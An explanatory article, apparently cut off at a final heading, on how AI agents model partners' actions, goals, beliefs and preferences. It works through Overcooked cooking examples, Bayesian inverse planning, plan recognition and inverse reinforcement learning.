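# How AI Agents Predict the Intentions and Plans of Others, and What This Means for Working with People

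## What does it mean for one agent to model another?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Many agents act alongside others, as a self-driving car does in traffic or a software assistant does with its user. Agent modelling is the study of how one agent can form expectations about another, such as its next action or its goal, and use them in its own decisions. The agent that makes the predictions is called the modelling agent, and the agent it predicts, human or artificial, is called its partner, or its opponent if their interests conflict.

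An AI cooking alongside a person in a small kitchen could plan as if the person were furniture. It would register where the person stands, but have no expectation about where they will be a moment later, or why. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) describes a planner for agents moving on a grid that rules out every step that could end in a collision, then chooses the remaining step that brings the agent closest to its goal. If another agent stops on the only shortest path, the agent using this planner can stand still forever, because stepping aside would lengthen its route. Zhu and Lin fixed this by having the planner treat a neighbour that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and find a way around it. Simple planners of this kind did well in most of their tests, which involved up to 50 agents, so planning without predicting others' behaviour can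 sometimes work, although the agents in those tests only had to keep out of each other's way.

Cooks working together have to do more than avoid collisions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, a 2023 paper on cooking with people, describes a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An AI cook that had trained with other programs ignored these trips and spoiled the person's tomato soup with onions. The mixed soup matched no order and was worth nothing.

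### The Overcooked kitchen

These kitchens come from Overcooked, a commercial video game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) simplified for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players each control a cook on a grid of squares. At every time step, each player can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or interact with whatever the cook is facing. A soup needs three onions in a pot and 20 time steps of cooking, after which a cook must put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense. In the experiments, a round lasts 400 time steps. If two cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024).

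Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, which have become the standard layouts. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily get in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup. Coordination Ring is a loop where two cooks travelling in opposite directions meet head-on. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, the best method is to pass onions across the counter, which is quicker than carrying them round it but easy to miss.

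### What a model is and what it predicts

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes some of the observed interaction history, such as the actions the partner took in various situations, and returns a prediction about some property of the partner. For example, a model of the partner's next action gives P(*a* | *H*), the probability of each action *a* given the history *H*. The definition doesn't specify how the function works, so it may be a table of counts, a library of recipes or a neural network. The modelling agent can use the predicted actions in its own planning. If the model predicts only a class of behaviour, such as "aggressive", the agent can choose a strategy prepared in advance for that class.

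The properties that a model may predict differ a good deal, and everyday speech runs several of them together.

| Property | Meaning | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | The partner's next single move | The cook will step left |
| Goal | An outcome the partner is trying to bring about | The cook wants to serve a tomato soup |
| Intention | A goal or action to which the partner has committed itself | With two pots to fill, the cook has settled on the left one |
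| Plan | The sequence of steps by which the partner means to reach its goal | Fetch a dish, collect the soup, carry it to the serving area |
| Belief | What the partner takes to be true, rightly or wrongly | The cook thinks the pot holds three onions, but it holds two |
| Skill | How well the partner carries out what it attempts | The cook takes twice as many steps as necessary |

An error about one property leads to errors about the others. Carroll and colleagues describe a position in Asymmetric Advantages in which the person stands near a finished soup and the dish dispenser, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. The best joint play is for the person to turn round and fetch the onion while the AI serves the soup. An onlooker would guess that the person means to pick up a dish and serve the soup. An AI that assumes perfect play predicts that the person will fetch the onion,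 so it heads for a dish, and both end up doing the same job.

A wrong model of another agent can be as bad as no model. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021) describes a kitchen in which a simulated person walked towards the onion dispenser without regard for the robot. The robot's model predicted that the person would give way, and the two got stuck.

### Terms for describing the problem

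The state fully describes the kitchen at one time step: where each cook stands and faces, what each is holding, and what is in the pots. The reward is the number an agent tries to accumulate, here the points for soup. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Once the modelling agent has predicted its partner's policy, it can look for a best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner.

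When an AI chooses its best response to a wrong prediction of what another agent will do, the mistake does more harm in cooperation than in competition. Carroll and colleagues show why with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI prepares for the opponent's strongest reply and expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the AI expects its partner to join it in choosing the best option, worth 8 to both, but gets 1 because the partner errs. This helps explain why programs that had practised only against other programs could beat experts at Go and still make poor teammates.

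Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself as partners. It tends to produce conventions that other partners don't share. In Coordination Ring, agents trained this way usually expected traffic to flow in one direction. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate well with a partner never met in training, without further training. An easy way to test for it is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

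Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents for each standard kitchen and compared their scores in self-play and cross-play. They then repeated the experiment, starting each practice round from a position drawn from games between different agents. Every agent still trained only with itself.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
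|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the kitchens, strangers cooperated well from the start. In the other three, much of the loss disappeared once the agents had practised from unfamiliar positions, though a gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures came from situations the agents had never seen and had little to do with reading a partner. A good score in the original Overcooked is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the other cook. Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game restricts what each cook can see. In one of its kitchens, only one cook sees the recipe, and the other has to infer the dish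 from the ingredients its partner carries. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses this kitchen as a test.

Inference of that kind usually rests on Bayes' rule, which states how far an observation should shift belief between rival hypotheses. For a hypothesis *h* and an observed action *a*,

P(*h* | *a*) = P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*a*).

P(*h*) is the belief before the observation, and P(*a*) is the overall probability of the action, summed over all the hypotheses. Suppose the person is equally likely to be fetching a dish or an onion, and would step left with probability 0.8 if fetching the dish and 0.2 if fetching the onion. One step left raises the probability of the dish from 0.5 to 0.8. A second step left, with the same probabilities, raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Finding defensible values for the 0.8 and the 0.2 is harder than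 the arithmetic, and methods of Bayesian goal inference exist largely to supply them.

### The simplest learned model

An agent can also start with no hypotheses and count how often the other agent takes each action. The mathematician George Brown proposed this method, called fictitious play, in 1951. Each player assumes that the other draws its actions from a fixed distribution, estimates that distribution from the counts so far, and plays a best response to it.

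Suppose that in Coordination Ring the person has made ten trips, seven clockwise and three anticlockwise. The AI's model then gives the person a 0.7 probability of going clockwise and 0.3 of going anticlockwise. If the AI gets a clear run when both cooks travel the same way and is blocked otherwise, its best response is to go clockwise, and it can expect a clear run seven times in ten. If the person's next trip is anticlockwise, the estimate for clockwise falls to 7/11, or about 0.64.

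Now suppose the person carried onions on the seven clockwise trips and a dish on the other three. The person is perfectly predictable, yet the AI meets them head-on every time they carry a dish. The obvious solution is to keep separate counts for separate situations, which Albrecht and Stone call conditional action frequencies. With one count for onions and another for dishes, the model predicts every trip correctly.

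Choosing which features of the situation the model should condition on is difficult. With too few, it misses the pattern, but with many, the table becomes too large to fill, because *n* features with *m* possible values each require up to *m*ⁿ separate distributions. Five features with four values each can require 1,024, and ten trips will leave nearly all of them empty. Some methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey therefore learn counts for many combinations of recent observations and rely on whichever combination currently gives the most certain prediction.

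Counting also adjusts slowly when the partner changes. If the person switches to anticlockwise for good after those ten trips, the AI goes the wrong way four more times before the tally reaches seven each. After a hundred trips in the same proportions, it would go the wrong way forty times, so a longer record makes the model slower to adjust. One poker program in the survey gives recent observations more weight for this reason, though each estimate then rests on less evidence.

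People often change their behavior in response to the agent. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw players work out that the AI always delivered soup by the same path and learn to keep clear of it. Counts of a player's actions from the first minute then describe someone who has not yet adapted to the AI. When both sides learn by fictitious play, the process settles down in some classes of game, including two-player zero-sum games, but not in all. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that players in a variant of rock-paper-scissors can cycle through strategies indefinitely.

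### Where the idea came from

Engineers were building opponent models soon after Brown's proposal. In 1953 Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories wrote a memo called "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine", about a device that guessed which way a person would push a lever. According to Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the device stored certain patterns in the player's behaviour and is very hard to beat. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), Shannon's colleague Hagelbarger described a penny-matching machine made of relays. His stated motive was practical, since a telephone company serves large numbers of people whose needs keep changing.

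Researchers working on game-playing programs took longer to see the value of such models. Chess programs mostly relied on minimax, which chooses the best move against a flawless opponent and so requires no knowledge of the real one. According to Albrecht and Stone, researchers had recognised by the 1980s and 1990s that real players have biases and limited foresight, and that a program that modelled these could do better than minimax. Much of this early work concerned competitive games, so many researchers still say "opponent modelling" even when the other agent is a teammate.

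Plan recognition developed separately, from attempts to explain how people make sense of one another's behaviour. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented the BELIEVER system as a psychological theory of how observers infer an actor's goal and organise the actions into a plan. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) treated the task as logical deduction and illustrated it with cooking. An observer with a complete cookbook sees a cook making spaghetti, which fits spaghetti marinara or spaghetti pesto. The observer then sees marinara sauce, which fits spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. If the observer assumes that both belong to one dish, only spaghetti marinara fits, and the observer can predict that the cook will boil the pasta.

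Kautz's method works only if the cookbook contains every plan and the cook makes no mistakes. It also can't rank the plans that fit the observed actions by likelihood, which Kautz acknowledged the probabilistic approach can do and called a major strength. He studied "keyhole" recognition, in which the cook does nothing to make the plan clear to the observer. In "intended" recognition, the cook acts so as to be understood, as a cooperative partner often will.

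Philosophy and psychology supplied the vocabulary for describing minds. From 1971 onwards, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, a method of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. Researchers in AI later developed inverse planning, which reverses Dennett's method by starting from observed actions and inferring which goals or beliefs would make them sensible.

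### Predicting without describing a mind

Shannon was right to put a question mark in the title "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine", because his machine anticipated people's choices without representing their beliefs or wishes. The same is true of one of the human models that Carroll and colleagues built, a small neural network trained only to copy recorded human play. It predicted what people would do in the kitchen much better than the self-play agents' policies did.

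If someone moves the onion dispenser to the opposite wall, a model made of counts keeps predicting the old route until new counts build up, while a model that assumes the person is trying to fetch an onion predicts the new route at once. Attributing goals has its own risk, because it usually involves assuming that the partner pursues them competently. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner built on the assumption that its partner would move optimally. Its scores dropped sharply when it was paired with a program that imitated people, apparently in large part because that program moved much more slowly than the planner predicted.

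Successful teamwork is also weak evidence of mind-reading. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had language models control a robot and a simulated human who shared household chores, over 1,000 tasks. Letting each agent see what its partner was doing reduced wasted effort for all four language models tested. Requiring each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. Some correct predictions only named the action the partner was already performing. Szlatincsán and colleagues caution that neither better coordination nor accurate prediction of this sort necessarily shows that a model attributes mental states to its partner.

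A sharper test is a case where the partner is mistaken. Suppose the pot holds two onions, but the person looked away and thinks it holds three. A model that tracks only the state of the kitchen predicts that the person will fetch another onion. A model that represents the person's belief predicts that they will get a dish and wait, because they think the soup is cooking.

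## How can a goal be inferred from actions?

Inverse planning supplies the numbers that Bayes' rule needs, such as the 0.8 and 0.2 for a cook stepping left. The modelling agent works out what its partner would do under each possible goal, using a planner much like one it might use for itself, and compares the answers with what the partner did. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the goals the partner might have and give each a prior probability.
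2. For each goal, work out how good each available action would be.
3. From these values, calculate how probable the observed actions are under each goal.
4. Multiply by the priors and rescale, so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The last step is Bayes' rule in a shorter form:

P(*goal* | *actions*) ∝ P(*actions* | *goal*) × P(*goal*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Turning values into probabilities takes an assumption about how reliably people choose well. Most researchers use the Boltzmann rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics:

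P(*a* | *g*) ∝ exp(β*Q*).

*Q* is the value of taking action *a* now and then continuing as well as possible towards goal *g*. If each step counts as −1 and nothing else affects the value, *Q* is minus the number of steps in the whole trip. The rationality parameter β measures how strongly the partner favours better actions. At β = 0 the partner moves at random, and at very high values it almost always chooses the best action.

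Suppose that onions lie three steps to a cook's left and plates three steps to the right. Each step has a reward of −1, and the AI initially considers the two goals equally likely. If the cook wants onions, going left takes three steps, so *Q* = −3. Stepping right first makes the trip five steps, so *Q* = −5. With β = 1, the probability that a cook who wants onions steps left is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or 0.88. For a cook who wants plates, it is 0.12. One step left therefore makes onions 88% likely, and a second makes them 98% likely. With β = 0.25, the same two steps give only 62% and 73%, because the AI now expects the cook to step away from the goal more often.

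An AI cook can also use the goal probabilities to predict the next step. After one step left at β = 1, the chance that the next step is also left is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79. The cook can use this chance to decide whether to clear the way.

Only the product of β and *Q* matters, so doubling the penalty for every step has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β from one experiment therefore means little in another that measures penalties differently. A modelling agent can also treat β as one more unknown and estimate it while the person moves, as some robots do.

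The prior probabilities of the goals need not be equal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a system that infers goals from written descriptions and initially gives a higher probability to goals that take less effort to reach.

### Comparison with human judgements

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals this way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three destinations marked A, B and C. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each destination was to be the dot's goal.

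Some of the mazes had a solid wall across the dot's path, and others had a wall with a gap. A dot that goes round a solid wall could be heading for either A or B. If the wall has a gap with a short cut to B, a dot that still goes round the wall is probably not heading for B. The viewers rated B as a less likely goal when there was a gap, even though the dot had made exactly the same moves. A planner gives the same result because it calculates what a dot heading for B would have done.

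Baker and colleagues tested three versions of inverse planning, each allowing different kinds of goal, and a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw each path and then judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete trips and predicted the route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement, where 1 is a perfect match.

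| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier on | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule nearly matched the best planner in the first experiment. Its errors came from mazes with a gap, when the latest steps fitted both goals A and B but the earlier path favoured one of them. So for most everyday movement, looking at where someone is heading may work nearly as well as inverse planning. The simple rule did much worse in the third experiment, where people who had seen the dot detour to the same spot from several starting points expected it to do so again.

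No version performed best every time, so the choice of which goals to allow matters as much as Bayes' rule. For example, a cook might step left and then right, toward the plates. If the goal is fixed, the two steps cancel out and the odds return to 50:50. If there is a one-in-four chance after each step that the cook picks a goal afresh, the later step counts for more, and plates become 67% likely (with β = 1).

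The estimate of how erratically an agent acts also depends on what the model assumes about its goals. In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted best at β = 0.5, and the model with changing goals at β = 2. If the goal was fixed, a change of direction could only be a mistake, so the best fit assumed a more erratic dot. A low β can therefore mean that the partner is careless or that the modeller has left out one of the partner's reasons.

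These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not whether the observers were right, since the dots followed paths the experimenters had drawn and had no goals of their own. An AI that matched people's judgements perfectly would also share their mistakes.

### Inferring beliefs along with desires

The 2009 models assumed that the dot knew the whole maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. In its main example, a student leaves the office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has only two parking spots for them. The student sees the Korean truck in the nearer spot, walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean truck.

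Sixteen people judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican food truck around the corner. The scene contained no Mexican truck, so a model that can infer only visible objects as goals can't produce this judgment.

The 2017 model reaches it by inferring beliefs and desires jointly. For a single action *A*, the calculation is

P(*B*, *D*, *P*, *S* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × P(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) × P(*P* | *S*) × P(*B*₀, *D*, *S*).

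The last term is the prior over the student's initial belief *B*₀, desires *D* and the real situation *S*. P(*P* | *S*) is the probability that the student sees *P* in situation *S*, which depends on the lines of sight from where the student is. P(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) is the probability that seeing *P* changes the student's belief from *B*₀ to *B*₁. P(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) is the Boltzmann rule again, except that the planner now uses what the student believes. Walking a long way past a good truck makes sense only if the student wanted a better one and thought it might be there.

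Baker and colleagues compared this model with three simpler ones. The first assumed the student had only true beliefs, the second treated walking as effortless, and the third predicted ratings directly from the student's movements, using up to 48 fitted weights without modelling the student's mind. The full model predicted people's ratings accurately in two experiments, and the comparisons showed that each of its components contributed. The version with only true beliefs couldn't reproduce the joint judgements at all.

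The same reasoning applies to the person who thinks a pot holds three onions when it holds two. Suppose a second pot holds finished soup. The AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the person is working on the unfinished pot, and a 30% chance that someone working on that pot has miscounted the onions. Then the person goes to fetch a dish.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of fetching a dish | After |
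|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished pot, thinks it is full | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Unfinished pot, knows an onion is missing | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Other pot, where soup is ready | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

The most likely explanation is that the person miscounted, and the AI could help by adding the missing onion. If the AI had assumed that the person's beliefs were always true, it would have estimated only a 31% chance that they were working on the unfinished pot, and might not have helped. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) extends joint inference to plans and uses the results to judge how well a sentence about someone's beliefs fits their behaviour.

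### Plan recognition by planning

Kautz's method of plan recognition needed a library containing every plan. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed that an observer can instead use an ordinary planning program to construct plans as needed, given only a description of what each action does and a list of possible goals.

Their first version, *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), kept a goal if at least one of its optimal plans fitted the observed actions. This made no allowance for mistakes, since a single wasted step could rule out the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a comparison of costs. For each goal *G* and observed sequence of actions *O*, the planner solves two problems. It finds the cheapest plan that includes *O* and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first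 cost minus the second, then

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the goals. In the example with onions and plates, a cook who wants plates needs at least 5 steps if they go left first, instead of 3. With β = 1, the likelihood of that step left is 0.12. A cook who wants onions must step left, so the likelihood is 1. This makes onions 89% likely to be the goal, close to the 88% from scoring the step directly.

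Ramírez and Geffner compare against plans that leave out the observed actions because measuring only how much those actions add to the cost of the best plan overall would lose information. Imagine an agent that can't move diagonally and has three possible goals, one straight ahead and the others ahead to the left and right. Its first move is forward, which is on a shortest route to each goal. But an agent heading for either side goal could also have started sideways without losing time, while an agent heading for the middle goal could not. The forward move is therefore evidence for the middle goal, and the comparison with plans that leave it out captures this.

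Another example shows that the method can handle inefficient paths. An agent starts at the bottom of an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals and takes a path that is not the shortest to any of them. The 2009 version would have rejected all six. After six moves, the shortest route to goal A that follows the observed path is about 3.2 longer than the shortest route that doesn't. For goal C the difference is only 0.8, so C is more likely. By the eleventh move, the method had identified E, the agent's actual goal.

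The method is approximate because it considers only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, those actions should have a probability of one in four, but the formula gives one in two. The method also assumes that the agent and the observer both know the full starting situation, so it can't represent a cook who has miscounted the onions.

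### Agents that plan badly

The Boltzmann rule describes someone who knows the best route but sometimes strays from it. People also make mistakes because they don't plan far enough ahead. A cook may carry a dish to the pot, notice that the pot still needs an onion, and have to put the dish down. Each step made sense given the cook's plan, which ended too soon.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, moved the randomness from the agent's actions to its planning. Their simulated agent searches for a plan until it has explored a limited number of states, then follows a partial plan to a promising state it found. It plans again when it completes the partial plan or meets something unexpected. The limit varies at random and is usually moderate, rarely very high. The order in which the agent explores states is also slightly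 random. The chance of exploring a given state next is proportional to exp(−*f*/γ), where *f* is the path cost to that state plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ sets the amount of noise.

The observer runs this process in reverse, using a set of guesses called particles, each containing a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the particles that predicted what happened. It occasionally drops poor guesses and copies good ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal that now looks plausible, or rework a plan from around the point where it stopped matching the observations.

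Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method in a maze of locked doors, where each key works only once and the agent wants one of three gems. In one case, the agent used its first key to get closer to the blue gem without first collecting two other keys it needed, which made the gem permanently unreachable. The method still identified the blue gem as the agent's goal. Ramírez and Geffner's method can't identify a goal that has become unreachable, because it assumes that the agent's goal is always achievable.

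Eight people also judged the agent's goal in ten such cases, six of which involved inefficient or failed plans. The method's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that used the Boltzmann rule, even though the standard method was given the complete paths in advance. This was partly because the standard method treated turning back as an ordinary mistake and continued to favour the old goal, while people and the planning model treated it as evidence that the agent had realised it needed something else.

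Eight observers is a very small sample, and much of the larger accuracy test used paths generated by the same planning model that the method assumes. A better check used 150 paths per task made by five people. Three-quarters of the way through each path, the method's first choice was right 79% of the time in the maze, compared with 33% for guessing. In a task where people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The Boltzmann method did better in one simple taxi task, identifying 92% of goals by that stage, compared with 67% for the newer method.

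### Why many goals make inference slow

Inverse planning requires planning for every possible goal, and planning for even one can be hard. Ramírez and Geffner's method solves two planning problems per goal, so their version of the block task, with 20 possible words, required solving 40. On 2010 computers, a planner that guaranteed optimal plans took about 24 minutes per case when given half of the actions, and it always placed the true word among the most likely. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but placed the true word among the most likely in only 54% of cases. Allowing it four minutes to improve its plans raised this to 100%.

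In a kitchen test with only three possible goals, the fast planner was as accurate as the slow one and took less than two seconds per case, compared with one to eight minutes. Shortcuts seem to reduce accuracy least when there are few possible goals.

The number of possible goals grows quickly because goals are often combinations. If a dish can contain any selection from ten ingredients, including none, there are 1,024 possibilities. If the person might also hold any of four beliefs about what is in the cupboard, the AI has 4,096 combinations to consider, and it has to update their probabilities while the person is still cooking. The possible orders of the steps add more combinations. Albrecht and Stone note that the number of possible plans often grows exponentially when tasks consist of many layers of smaller tasks.

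Planning only when necessary can save time. Methods that work out a complete policy for each goal do most of their computation before the first observation. In the maze with three gems, the standard Boltzmann method took 3,326 seconds to prepare, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method took 3.3 seconds. Their method is faster because it extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it. The saving is smaller with more goals. With 20 possible attacks on a computer network, preparation took over six minutes.

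Another solution is to let the observations suggest the goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), an observer who sees the letter "i" on top of "n" proposes "pink" as a word the person might be spelling. The observer then uses Bayesian inference to test the proposals against later moves. This method can miss the right goal, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the goals that have been proposed. In more recent systems, a language model proposes the goals. In *MindZero* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained one to estimate the goals' probabilities as well.

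### From one goal to lasting preferences

The methods so far infer a partner's current goal, such as fetching a tomato. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what the partner values in general. It uses demonstrations, usually many, to estimate a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every state. From fifty rounds of play, an AI might infer that the person puts a negative value on handling onions, and it could use this in a kitchen that neither of them has seen before.

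*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) summarises how the field developed. The first methods, from 2000 and 2004, looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Later researchers relaxed this to allow for imperfect behaviour. Since 2008, the most common approach has applied the Boltzmann rule to whole sequences of actions, assuming that people choose a sequence with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Researchers often prefer learning rewards to copying behaviour, because a copy can't do better than the person it imitates and may fail in a new environment.

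An observer may need several episodes to infer a person's preference, because people sometimes choose what takes less effort over what they prefer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time* (Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, 2024) gives the example of Janice, who takes tea when the coffee is on a high shelf. She may prefer tea, or she may not want to climb a ladder for the coffee. If she later takes coffee when both are within easy reach, it seems she chose tea earlier to avoid the ladder.

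Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning with ten people, who watched robots choose between two charging stations at different distances. Each robot made five trips, and the viewers updated their ratings of its preference after each one. A Bayesian model that carried its conclusions forward from trip to trip accounted for 78% of the variation in the viewers' average ratings, without being fitted to their data. The model's inferences were more cautious than the viewers', which could be an advantage in an assistant that acts on its guesses.

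### Separating what people want from how they err

An AI that uses the Boltzmann rule can mistake a repeated error for a preference, because the rule treats errors as independent. In Counter Circuit, a person might always carry onions the long way round because they haven't noticed that they can pass them across the counter. If the long way takes four extra steps and β = 1, the rule gives each such trip a probability of about 0.018. If the person instead enjoys the walk just enough to find both methods equally good, each trip has a probability of 0.5. Even if the AI initially considered this enjoyment a million times less likely than no enjoyment, five trips would make it more likely by about 17 to 1.

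Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the difficulty goes beyond the Boltzmann rule. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward, even if only by ignoring the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly.

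Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this remedy, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
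- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants to do the opposite at each moment, and always fails.

Any correct explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations consist of that description plus a few extra lines.

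They also proved that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives an equally good explanation of similar length. The Boltzmann rule shows why, since exp(β*Q*) stays the same if β and *Q* both change sign. With β = 1, a cook who steps left is 88% likely to want onions. With β = −1, which means the cook tends to choose the worse action, the same cook is 88% likely to want plates. The cook's movements can't rule out the negative value, so researchers exclude it by assuming that people usually act in their own interests.

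The results about simplicity depend on the programming language, and hold for those in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would accept is much more complicated than the absurd ones. They support this with evidence that biases vary in detailed ways and that people disagree about what is rational. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't be used to distinguish a sensible explanation from its reversed version.

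The shortest program that describes a person's behaviour may represent what they want and how they think, but its length wouldn't identify which part was the reward. The same program could also be part of an explanation in which the person wants nothing. Someone would still have to look inside the program and recognise the goals, using some idea of what goals are like.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem either, because their answers are also behaviour and may contain errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

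People infer each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, and that AI systems will need such assumptions too. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it.

Researchers have tried several ways to account for people's planning errors. Some have inferred preferences together with a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning. Another method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts from the Boltzmann rule and adjusts the planner to fit a person's systematic errors. They are more doubtful about treating every bias as the best use of limited brainpower, partly because this would assume that people want what evolution favors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a narrower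 assumption of the same kind with their limited planner. Its success with real people suggests that a rough account of how people plan can be enough when the list of possible goals is short.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the AI does with its conclusions. Every explanation that fits a person's policy predicts the same movements in that kitchen, so an AI that only needs to stay out of the way can use any of them. An AI meant to help has to choose between them, because it should start passing onions across the counter if the person walks the long way round by mistake, but leave them alone if they like the walk.

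## How does an agent recognise which kind of partner it has?

In inverse planning, an agent works out from scratch what a partner would do under each possible goal. An agent that has worked with many partners can instead compare a new partner with earlier ones. It keeps a set of candidate descriptions, called types, and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how well that type predicts the partner's actions. Game theorists, beginning with John Harsanyi in 1967, used types to analyse games whose players are unsure about one another.

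Albrecht and Stone describe a type as a complete model of how a partner chooses its actions. A programmer can write the types by hand, or the agent can learn them from earlier partners or from records of past play. A type can also be a model that keeps learning, such as a table of counts. Experiments in the survey found that the starting probabilities given to the types can affect an agent's score in the long term.

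A simple count of trips failed to predict the person in Coordination Ring who carried onions clockwise and dishes anticlockwise. Suppose the AI cook has met three types of partner before. One always goes clockwise, one always goes anticlockwise, and one takes onions clockwise and dishes anticlockwise. Each follows its habit nine times in ten, and the AI initially considers them equally likely. The person then takes an onion clockwise and a dish anticlockwise. A partner with a fixed direction would follow their habit on one trip and break it on the other, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A partner of the third type would follow their habit on both, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability that the person is the third type therefore rises from a third to 82%. Another such pair of trips raises it to 98%, so four trips are enough when the AI only has to choose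 between three types.

### Acting on an uncertain guess

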